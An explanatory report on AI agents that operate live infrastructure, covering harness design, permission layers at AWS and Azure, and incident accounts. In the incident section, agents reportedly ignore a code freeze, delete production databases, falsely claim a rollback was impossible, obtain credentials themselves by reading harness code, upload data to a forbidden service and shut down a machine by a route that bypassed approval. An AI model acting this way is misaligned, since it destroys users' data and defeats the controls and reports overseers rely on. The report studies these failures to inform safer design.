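# Autonomous AI agents in site reliability engineering and system administration: restrictions, trust and assurance

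## What does an operations agent do, and why is its work risky?

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates or changes running computer infrastructure by calling tools in a loop. It works on production, the live systems that serve users, rather than the copies engineers use for development and testing. Microsoft says its agents have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents across its own services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google has run its internal agent, AI Operator, on thousands of incidents.

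Companies have long employed system administrators to assemble existing software into a service, keep it running and respond when something breaks. Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of the company's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE), explains that the main weakness of this arrangement is that the team has to grow with the traffic, because more users bring more events to handle by hand. Google's alternative was SRE, the practice of using software engineering to keep large software services available. Google hires programmers to run its services, caps their manual operations work at half their time, and expects them to spend the rest writing software that makes the manual work unnecessary.

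Engineers take turns on call. When monitoring software detects a problem that needs immediate human attention, it alerts the on-call engineer, who must then work quickly. Google found that engineers with a playbook, a set of troubleshooting steps written in advance, restore a service about three times as fast as engineers who improvise. Operations agents are an attempt to cut that time further and to handle incidents for which nobody wrote a playbook.

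### One incident, from alert to verification

Microsoft published a walk-through of a small outage that one of its engineers staged on 10 April 2026. The engineer ran a sample online shop on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs in containers and spreads them over many machines. A container is an isolated package that holds a program and whatever it needs. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that each container can have a memory limit, which the system enforces on the running program. According to Grafana's *Out-of-memory issues*, Linux kills a container that exceeds its limit, and Kubernetes then tries to restart it. The engineer set the limit for the shop's order service too low for the program even to start, so Linux kept killing it and Kubernetes kept restarting it.

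A simple rule triggers the alert for this kind of fault when a container has been in a crash loop at some point in the last five minutes and its restart count has risen in the last fifteen. In the demonstration, the engineer typed a request into the agent's chat window instead of waiting for an alert.

For the diagnosis, the agent looked at the container's logs and found them empty, which meant that the program had died before writing a line. The exit code was 137, which Linux reports when something kills a process by force. The agent also checked the configuration and found no setting that offered another explanation for the memory use. It concluded that the limit of 20 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte) was too small for a program that normally used about 50. The mitigation, the change that stops or reduces the harm, was to raise the limit to 128. For verification,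 the agent watched the new container settle at 74 mebibytes with no restarts. The sequence took about four minutes, and nobody touched the cluster by hand.

The agent's written reasoning incorrectly described the 20-mebibyte limit as 12.8 times lower than the normal 50 mebibytes, when it is 2.5 times lower. The diagnosis was still correct, but an engineer reading that explanation under pressure would have had to work out whether the error mattered.

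In another incident in the same session, an alert fired for one service, which was failing with exit code 1. The agent took this code to mean that the service had not run out of memory, and traced the fault to a processor limit that was too low. It then found three more workloads short of processor time and patched all four, including the shop's database. Everything recovered, but the agent had changed four workloads in response to an alert about one. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system one wrong action can damage. A bad patch to a database can hurt every service that depends on it.

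These faults were planted in a small system, so the timings are weak evidence of how long a messy outage in a large one would take. The sequence of alert, diagnosis, mitigation and verification is the same in both.

### The model, the harness and the tools

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that runs the loop, supplies the tools and applies policy. It sends the model the alert, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to call one of the tools with specific arguments. The harness decides whether to allow the call, runs it if allowed, adds the result to the model's context and prompts the model for the next step. In Google's AI Operator, this loop includes a set waiting period after a mitigation. The agent then stops if the alert has cleared and otherwise begins a new investigation.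 If it cannot find the cause or the case falls outside its permitted bounds, it hands the incident and its notes to an engineer.

Models increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard to replace separate custom connectors for each data source. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The harness requests the list of tools from the server, the model picks one, and the harness sends the call.

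Whoever builds an MCP server decides how much power its tools give the agent. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for operations agents, provides MCP servers for metrics, logs and request traces, plus one that runs any command in kubectl, the standard command-line program for controlling Kubernetes. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), another test environment, provides 19 tools, including separate ones for actions such as restarting, scaling and rolling back a service. A policy layer checks the target of each change before it is made and caps the number of actions. The general command tool lets the agent do whatever its credentials allow, while the narrower tools require the builder to foresee each kind of repair.

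MCP does not make any of this safe on its own. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a harness should treat an unlabeled tool as destructive. But the labels are only hints. In a post on these labels, MCP's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) point out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and they advise developers to rely on other controls for guarantees.

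### Identities, roles and permissions

The cloud provider enforces one such control. Each call to the provider comes from an identity, which may be a person's account or one created for a program by the operator (the organisation that runs the infrastructure and deploys the agent on it). The operator assigns roles to each identity. A role is a bundle of permissions, such as "read logs" or "change container settings", that applies within a scope, such as one project or one group of resources. The provider checks the identity's roles before it acts and refuses any call that they do not cover, regardless of the model's reasoning.

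In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent had its own identity and was limited to a single resource group. Microsoft offers a Reader permission level for investigation and a privileged level that permits changes. A separate run mode setting determines whether the agent waits for approval or acts directly. The engineer advises operators to begin with Reader permissions and approval, and to combine privileged access with direct action only for narrow, trusted kinds of incident. The engineer also admits to giving the agent broader permissions than a production system should have, so that it could finish the repair. Other operators are likely to be tempted to do the same, because an agent with too few permissions stops halfway.

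The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that agents at Google must not use the standing credentials of the engineers who built them, because a single bad prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Each agent needs an identity distinct from any person's, and gets access only on demand. Least privilege is hard to apply to an incident because nobody knows at the start which permissions the agent will need.

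### Reading, reversible changes and irreversible changes

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of operations agents, objects to treating a log query and a rollback command as equivalent just because both are tool calls. It is more useful for an operator to classify tool calls by what it takes to undo them.

Searching logs and listing container states are reads, which don't change the service but still carry risks. A read can expose passwords, which is why Tian and colleagues forbid access to protected secrets. It can also bring in text that an outsider planted to steer the model (prompt injection).

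Raising a memory limit is reversible, and so is draining a site, which means directing user traffic away from it. An engineer can put the old limit back or restore the traffic, but cannot recover the requests that failed in the meantime. The danger also depends on timing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that a drain may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk during a regional peak, when the remaining sites have little spare capacity.

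Deleting a database along with its backups is irreversible, as is destroying a virtual machine before anyone has saved the contents of its disk. These actions don't always look drastic. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which agents updated virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud. Attaching an extra disk left the machine running, but switching a machine from the "standard" to the "spot" type meant destroying it and creating a new one. In one of the tools tested, that switch requires editing only a single attribute in a file, and the tool then destroys the machine automatically. Three of the four agents had to do the steps one at a time, and they failed while trying to save the old machine's image. Today's models would do better than the early ones tested, but the interfaces still make destroying a machine look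 like a small edit.

### How an agent differs from a script

Operations teams have used automation for decades, usually as scripts that an engineer can read before they run to know which commands they may issue. An agent instead chooses each step based on the result of the last one. In *The Agent that investigates itself*, the Microsoft engineer sanchitmehta (2026) describes an agent investigating an alert that a cache had become less effective. The cache saves the company from processing the same text twice. Without a script for the investigation, the agent split the problem between two subagents, copies that work in parallel. It found that some of the traffic behind the alert consisted of requests too short for the cache to store, and it traced the real decline to one code change that had reordered the text.

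The same team had earlier tried the cautious design, in which the agent used log queries and tools that engineers had prepared in advance. It worked on the incidents those engineers had foreseen. When the team gave the agent source code, files and a command shell to explore with, on-call engineers judged that it had addressed the real cause in 75% of novel incidents, up from 45%. So the freedom that makes an agent hard to review beforehand is also a large part of its value. In *AI in SRE*, a blog post that accompanies Google's white paper of the same name, Malesevic and Heiser describe AI-based systems as "not always deterministic" and see no need to replace conventional automation that already works.

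The risk also grows with the number of calls. The agent that Yang and colleagues built to click through a web portal averaged 46 steps when setting up virtual machines, and a long investigation shared by several subagents may well take hundreds of calls. If, for illustration, each call had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful call in 300 would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The real figure should be lower because most calls in an investigation are reads, but a small error rate per call may still add up to a significant risk over an incident.

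An agent can also achieve the same effect in several ways. Yang and colleagues compare four ways to manage the same cloud: a programming library, a command line, files that declare the desired infrastructure, and the web portal. A rule that blocks the delete command in the terminal leaves three other ways to delete a machine, and an agent that meets an error will often try another way without intending to evade the rule. A permission check at the provider covers all four, because they all end in calls to the provider's programming interface. Even then, an agent that is not allowed to delete a service can take it offline by reducing the number of running copies to zero.

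### Levels of autonomy

Operators can divide the work between people and an agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels, which differ in who performs each part.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the change | Makes the change | Handles incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | People | People | People | People |
| L1, assisted | Agent | People | People | People |
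| L2, partial autonomy | Agent | People | Agent | People |
| L3, high autonomy | Agent | Agent, in specific well-defined cases | Agent | People |
| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

(The white paper's table heads the approval column "Mitigate", but its text calls that step approval.) At L2, the agent must stop at an approval gate until an authorised person agrees. Google treats this partly as a temporary stage in which engineers learn whether to trust the safety checks. At L3, the agent can take bounded actions without approval. At L4, it plans a series of actions, watches their effects, and tries something else or reverses course if they fail.

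Autonomy levels apply more to kinds of incident than to whole agents. AI Operator, for example, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

Published evidence is thinnest for agents with the most authority. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 13 operations systems that researchers had evaluated directly. Eight only read data and diagnosed problems, while five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. Researchers evaluated four of those five in controlled settings. No evaluation covered the complete sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Companies don't publish work on all their agents, so practice may be ahead of this count, but outside operators cannot inspect the unpublished work.

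Google's handbook attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. A mitigation is also such a change, and the agent makes it under time pressure, on partial evidence, while something is already broken. The order service in Microsoft's demonstration failed because an engineer set its memory limit to 20 mebibytes, and it recovered because the agent raised the limit to 128. Both edits need the same permission, so withholding it would prevent the agent from causing such an outage but would also limit the agent to explaining one.

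## What has gone wrong when agents acted on live systems?

Most of the well-documented accidents involve coding agents, which write and change software for a developer, rather than operations agents. The coding agents did damage because they also had access to production systems. Less has been published about failures of operations agents, and the most useful account is Microsoft's description of four failures in its Azure SRE Agent.

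### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that builds applications from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an application with Replit's agent. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records on executives and about 1,200 on companies.

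Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no setting that would enforce it. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the development version and the live application shared a single database, so when some queries came back empty and the agent ran destructive commands, it destroyed live records.

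The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SaaStr says the agent made the false claim because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An operator who believes such a claim may give up on data that can still be recovered.

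NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to Fortune (2025), Masad also announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit's current documentation describes the two databases as separate. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode amounts to an enforceable freeze. When Lemkin tried to impose another freeze after the deletion, the agent broke it within seconds.

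### Kiro at Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to examine their spending went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers in this case did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

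Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it called user error, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

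These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its post, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees agree that the agent had an engineer's full permissions. The overly broad role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete a live environment to fix something. Amazon says a person could have done the same, but that leaves open whether an engineer would have chosen to.

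Employees said that a second outage, which happened earlier, involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The next day it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the event affected only an internal system, but Amazon has not published enough detail for outsiders to check.

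### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and that volume held the production database. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, which Railway stored in the volume itself.

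The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane wrote the post during this period and described three months of data as gone. Railway later recovered all of it, according to the company's public response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups.

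Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about a good deal, but both say that the agent used a Railway API token it had found in a stored file, and both print the same single request to delete the volume. The backups disappeared in that request too. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), an article built around an interview with the head of an identity security company, wrongly says that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database, and then searched for the backups and deleted them.

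Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why a token for managing domains could delete a database. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access. As Abdelwahab describes it, a project token restricts where the holder can act more than what the holder can do there, so a token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the volume.

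Railway's web dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has now extended the delay to the API, and Tom's Hardware interpreted the company's post as an admission of some fault.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the conversation, which may not match what led to the action. Both companies confirm the request and the token's permissions, but the only evidence for the mistaken guess is the agent's own reply.

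### A production database taken for a test one, July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a developer who connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 to the live database of their personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account, and its title quotes the agent's message to the developer.

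The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of a structure using a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a shadow database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated history that did not include them. The developer recovered or recreated most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

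The command looks harmless because its stated purpose is to show differences, and a filter that blocks commands containing words like "delete" would probably have let it through. The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped, and reported it, which is better than Replit's agent did for Lemkin a year earlier, but the tables were already gone. This account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, so it is less well supported than the PocketOS case, in which two parties with opposed interests agree on the main facts.

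### What carries over to operations agents

Replit's main remedy was to keep the agent away from the production database. That suits a coding agent, which can usually work on a copy, but it is little help for an operations agent, whose purpose is to repair the live system. An operator can narrow an operations agent's access but cannot remove it without giving up the repairs.

Another difference is that coding agents often run with a developer's credentials, or with any they find on the developer's machine, while operations agents are usually designed to have their own identity. The PocketOS accident would have been less likely under that design, provided the agent could not reach stronger credentials.

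The software around the two kinds of agent has a common origin, however. Microsoft says its first design for Azure SRE Agent put the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code that the model wrote on the same machine, a layout inherited from coding assistants. That layout works better when a developer is watching the screen. Azure SRE Agent worked without that immediate oversight, and some of Microsoft's failures resulted from the layout.

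### Four failures in Azure SRE Agent

During an early test of how the agent submits code changes, its temporary credential for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The harness was supposed to fetch credentials and decide how much access they gave, but the agent got new ones itself by prompting a researcher to complete a login, then stored them for reuse. It was able to do this because it could read the harness's source code, including the login procedure. As at PocketOS, the trouble began when a credential didn't work and the agent tried to get around the problem.

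On another occasion the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert, but had no tool for reading images. It sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Microsoft's instructions to the agent prohibited this, but the network allowed it. The screenshot was a test image, so no customer data was exposed, but a real one might have contained customer data.

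The agent also found a credential that someone had left in a customer's code. It copied the credential into its investigation summary and into its memory, where it added a note forbidding its use. The note did nothing to contain the secret, which was now in two places that engineers don't normally check when they replace exposed credentials.

The remaining failure is the closest to ordinary operations work. Microsoft had instructed the agent to run five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines (shutting them down and releasing their hardware). In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and shut the machine down. It did this through a route that the approval policy did not cover, so nobody had a chance to object. A script with the same five checks would have stopped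 at the fourth if its author had written it to stop when a check could not run.

None of the four incidents involved an attacker. Microsoft doesn't say what losses the shutdown caused or whether anyone was using the machine. It has since rebuilt the system so that the main controls are outside the agent's reach.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Several of these cases had more than one cause.

| Cause | Cases |
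|---|---|
| Excess access | Replit; Kiro; PocketOS; the July 2026 database; Azure SRE Agent's self-acquired credential, uploaded image and stored secret |
| Wrong target | Replit; PocketOS, by the agent's account; the July 2026 database |
| Missing evidence | Azure SRE Agent's virtual machine; PocketOS; probably Replit |
| No separate backup | PocketOS, as far as the customer could see; the July 2026 database, in part |

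Excess access is the most common label in the table, but it is easier to apply after an incident than before, because any agent that does damage must have had enough access to do it. A fairer test is whether the access broke least privilege. The PocketOS token clearly did, because managing web domains doesn't require permission to delete a database. Least privilege could have prevented that deletion. The July 2026 case is less clear, since the developer wanted the agent to repair the live database's structure, which requires broad rights over its tables. In the virtual machine case, the agent needed the permission it misused, so least privilege would not have prevented the damage.

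The wrong-target errors, which engineers also make, have more to do with how people name and separate their systems. At Replit, the development and production databases were the same database. At PocketOS, the agent reported assuming that an action taken from staging would stay in staging. The Prisma command accepted the live database as disposable because the agent had put the live database's address in the field for a disposable one. In all three cases, the system that received the command either could not tell or did not check that the target was live.

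The agents carried on when evidence was missing. The virtual machine case is the clearest example because Microsoft had specified the checks in advance, so we know which ones the agent lacked. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, never looked up which environments used the volume. Replit's agent seems to have acted on empty query results without finding out why they were empty, though the published accounts are not detailed enough to be sure.

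Backups don't prevent deletions, but they largely determined how much damage each deletion did. Lemkin got the data back through a rollback that the agent had said would not work. Crane lost a weekend, and would have lost three months of bookings if Railway had not kept copies elsewhere. Crane was lucky that those copies existed, because PocketOS had not arranged them and did not know whether Railway could use them. The July 2026 developer had partial backups and recovered some of the data.

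### Why the cases give no failure rate

Operators would like to know how often an agent does harm per action or per incident it handles. The published cases aren't enough to calculate either rate, because they include only some of the harmful events and none of the totals, which would also count the thousands of restarts that worked and that nobody reports.

Dividing the four failures by Microsoft's 35,000 or more mitigated incidents would not give a meaningful failure rate. At least two of the four happened in tests, and Microsoft chose them to explain a redesign, so they are failures it already had a response to. The 35,000 also counts only the incidents that ended well.

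Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their accidents. The Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), after several later outages at Amazon, an internal document first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

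Other pressures make incidents more likely to become public. Dramatic losses attract attention, such as the reported deletion of a finished season of television in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. An agent that patches the wrong service and wastes twenty minutes of an engineer's time will rarely make the news. The public cases therefore overrepresent deletions, and probably also small firms and individuals who have no communications department to stop them from posting.

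The largest published tally, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by the data security company Cyera, covers September 2023 to May 2026 and has the same limits. Cyera started with 7,246 records from GitHub issues, incident databases, research papers, news reports and developers' discussion threads. It verified 344 cases of harm to organisations, 188 of them with no outside attacker. Those 188 cases are 2.6% of the records, but this is a share of reported problems and does not measure how often agents fail in use.

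The figure of 188 warrants some caution. In a shorter post about the same research, Cyera describes the 188 as the cases that "hit production", which is a different criterion from having no attacker. An attacker can steer an agent into production, and an unprompted mistake can stay on a developer's laptop. Cyera also sells a product, Agent Guardian, to address the problem it is counting. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), from Cyera's marketing series for that product, opens with what is evidently the Replit case and says that the agent generated fake records to hide the deletion. In The Register's day-by-day account, however, Lemkin complained about fake data covering up bugs before he discovered the deletion. If Cyera confused the details of the most famous case, it may have confused those of others. The tally is still reasonable evidence that there have been more than a handful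 of such accidents.

Another vendor, the operations platform company StackGen, reviewed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since the previous year in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, Channel Dive reports. StackGen's count is lower mostly because it covers a narrower kind of harm over a shorter period, so the two counts do not contradict each other. Neither count shows whether agents are getting safer, because the use of agents has grown at the same time.

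Surveys avoid some of the selection, since they also ask firms that would never have published anything. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports one by the research firm EMA. The 65% is a share of firms, so a firm whose agents overstepped once counts the same as one whose agents did so a thousand times. Suppose that each task has the same independent chance p of going out of scope and that every firm has run n tasks. The share of firms with at least one such event is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If that share is 0.65, p is roughly one in 100 if each firm ran 100 tasks, and roughly one in 100,000 if each ran 100,000. The survey result is consistent with both rates, which would lead an operator to very different decisions. Out-of-scope actions also don't necessarily cause damage.

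Operators most need to know how agents compare with engineers doing the same work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. The company could check this by comparing the fraction of changes that cause an incident when engineers and agents work on comparable systems. Until a company publishes such figures, estimates have to come from controlled tests, in which researchers record successes as well as failures.

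## What do developers allow, forbid and hold for approval?

Operators cannot yet compare agents by how often they do harm, but they can compare what each agent may do. AWS and Microsoft both publish the restrictions on their operations agents, AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent. (AWS has recently renamed its agent AWS Ops Agent, but the independent tests of it date from before the change.)

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
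|---|---|---|
| Reads | On by default | On by default |
| Writes | Off by default; once on, only operations on AWS's list | Off until the customer grants a role that permits them; then almost any command |
| Deletions | Agent refuses, even after approval | Agent refuses, even after approval |
| Secrets | Customer can permit reading stored parameters and decrypting data | Agent refuses all commands for Azure's secret store |
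| Identity changes | Outside the default role; agent always refuses some | Possible if the agent's own role permits them |
| Default mode | Approval for every change | Approval for the agent in general, but none for response plans and scheduled tasks |
| Who may approve | The operator, whom AWS's audit log identifies | Holders of the agent's Administrator role |

For changes other than deletions, AWS restricts its agent to a list of permitted changes, while Microsoft always blocks a short list of commands and leaves the rest to the permissions that the customer grants.

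### AWS DevOps Agent as a read-only tool

Until August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate an outage but could not repair it. Its built-in tools could open tickets and support cases but could not make any other changes. AWS described this limit as one of its defences against prompt injection. Customers could add their own tools through MCP servers, but AWS advised them to allow only read-only actions.

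AWS gave slightly inconsistent accounts of what limited the agent to read-only access. In guidance from December 2025, AWS told customers to grant read-only permissions and called its identity and access management (IAM) policies "the only way to truly limit" what the agent could reach. In its security documentation, AWS described further controls inside the agent that apply even when the customer's role grants too much access.

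A published test suggests that AWS's internal controls do restrict DevOps Agent. In *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, Takayama (2026) gave the agent an administrator's permissions and asked it to count events in an audit log. The agent found the right table and ran a query that scanned about 6.25 gigabytes, but the query failed because AWS denied the write that would have stored the result. The administrator policy permits such writes, so the denial probably came from AWS's internal controls.

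AWS changes these controls often. In Takayama's June test, the controls stopped the agent from even looking up the table. AWS published nine versions of the agent's standard read policy between 26 March and 2 July 2026, and the last two updates only added permissions. According to AWS's *What's new*, on 5 August the company widened the internal controls to allow every action in its general read-only policy and a few others, such as decryption. Customers must still add these permissions to the agent's role themselves. The optional permissions let the agent read data including stored files, database rows and the parameters that applications load at startup, which sometimes include passwords.

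### The layers around a change

On 25 August 2026 AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read operations work by default, but the agent cannot create or modify anything until the customer registers an action role for each account that the agent may change and then turns on a setting called agent actions. Takayama (2026) walks through both steps in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*.

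The action role limits what the agent can do in that account, but the agent never works with the role's full permissions. When a person approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, a second set of permissions that covers only the approved operation and the resources it affects. AWS allows only what the role and the session policy both permit.

The agent composes the session policy, but it can include only supported operations from a list that AWS maintains. Neither a broader role nor a person's approval can add an operation that is not on the list.

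The agent also refuses some operations even if an operator approves them, according to AWS documentation that Takayama quotes. It will not delete resources such as machines, storage buckets, database tables or functions, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials. It will not change a permissions boundary, a cap that an administrator places on an identity, because that cap may constrain the agent itself. It also will not pass a role to another service. An agent that could start a machine with a powerful role might use the machine to do things that its own credentials forbid.

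These layers are easier to reason about as sets. Take an operation to mean one action on one resource, and let:

- R be the operations that the action role allows
- L be the operations on AWS's supported list
- A be the operations that the person has approved
- D be the operations that the agent always refuses.

The operations that can run are then

E = (R ∩ L ∩ A) \ D

An operation is allowed only if it is in R, L and A and not in D. Approving more operations enlarges A, but it cannot add anything to L or remove anything from D. If a customer makes R too wide by mistake, no harm results as long as L, A or D still blocks the dangerous operation.

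An approval may cover more than the wording about a specific operation suggests. When the agent needs approval, it pauses until the customer's software sends back a message that resumes it. AWS's reference page for that message, *ApprovalAction*, gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels. The page does not define "broader". An operator who cares about the difference can check the resulting session policy, which Takayama was able to open in the AWS console.

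E does not depend on whether a change is a sensible repair. A route that sends traffic to the wrong place passes through all four sets as easily as the right one, so the person who approves the change and any checks that run before and after it have to catch a bad repair.

### A firewall rule and a route

Takayama tried directed actions within three days of their release, using a demonstration system that AWS publishes for practising on network faults.

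To create one fault, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed a plan that included adding a rule to allow the traffic again. Takayama asked it to carry out the plan, but the operation never ran. The default role allowed the change (it was in R), but AWS's list did not include it (it was not in L).

The other fault cut a network's connection through a gateway that private machines use to reach the internet. The agent proposed creating a route, which was an operation on the list, and asked for approval. Takayama approved it, the agent created the route, and the application recovered.

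Adding a firewall rule and adding a route are about equally easy to undo, so reversibility doesn't explain why AWS supported only one of them. Perhaps AWS worried that a careless firewall rule could open a database to the whole internet. In AWS's own demonstration, the agent diagnosed a fault and wrote a repair that it could not perform. An operator who had planned to rely on the agent would have discovered this limit during an outage.

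AWS has since extended the feature. According to its *Document history*, AWS expanded directed actions on outside services, including GitHub and the paging service PagerDuty, on 20 November 2026. On 2 December it added mitigation plans that the agent runs one stage at a time, with some steps left for people to do by hand. The agent now shows the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and AWS states that "nothing runs until you approve".

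### What Azure SRE Agent can run

Azure SRE Agent also can't change anything by default, because it has only Azure's Reader role. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the customer can then assign roles that permit changes to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, which contains everything a team runs on Azure. Microsoft advises starting with a single resource and using subscription-wide access only for development and testing.

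Once the agent has such a role, it can run almost any Azure CLI command that the role covers. Microsoft has no equivalent of AWS's list of supported changes, so no such list would have stopped this agent from restoring a firewall rule.

Microsoft does block a few things at the level of the command:

- The agent never runs commands that delete or remove something. It returns an error that sends the person to the Azure website.
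- It runs no commands at all for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and encryption keys.
- Before changing a resource it checks for a management lock, a marker that an operator can place on the resource. If the lock is read-only, the agent cannot modify the resource, whatever its role.

The lock is probably the most useful of these to an operator because it can protect one important database without a redesign of the agent's permissions. The usual command for removing a lock is also a delete command, so the agent should not be able to remove one either.

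The Key Vault block covers only one place where secrets are kept. It would not have helped when Azure SRE Agent copied a credential into its own memory, because the agent found the credential in a customer's code. The block on deletions also would not have applied when the agent deallocated a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks, because deallocating a machine does not delete it.

Microsoft also lists the command that assigns roles among the changes its agent can make, but the command works only if the agent's own role permits it. Azure's Contributor role, which Microsoft uses as an example, does not permit assigning roles, but the Owner role does. An agent with the Owner role could therefore give itself or another identity more access, so the customer can't treat the agent's permissions as fixed. AWS excludes this kind of change from its default action role.

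### When Azure SRE Agent asks first

The agent's run mode is either Review, in which it proposes a change and waits for a person to approve or deny it, or Autonomous, in which it makes the change and reports afterwards. In the notation above, with P for the permissions of the agent's identity and B for the blocked commands, Autonomous mode leaves P \ B. Nobody's approval narrows that set, so the customer's choice of role has to do nearly all the work. (An Administrator can also let the agent run a command with their own credentials when P is too small.)

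Microsoft's documentation gives separate default modes for the agent as a whole and for individual incident response plans and scheduled tasks. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but this setting applies only when no plan or task assigns a mode. Plans and tasks default to Autonomous, so the agent handles an incident that triggers a response plan in Autonomous mode unless someone has changed the plan's setting.

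This default is odd because Microsoft itself recommends Review for production incidents. It does no harm while the agent has only the Reader role. It becomes dangerous when a customer sets up a response plan, later grants the agent a role that permits changes, and assumes that the agent will still ask for approval because its general setting is Review. In the notice customers read before turning on actions for AWS's own agent, AWS tells them, "Every change needs your approval." Azure SRE Agent requires approval only in Review mode, and only for some kinds of change.

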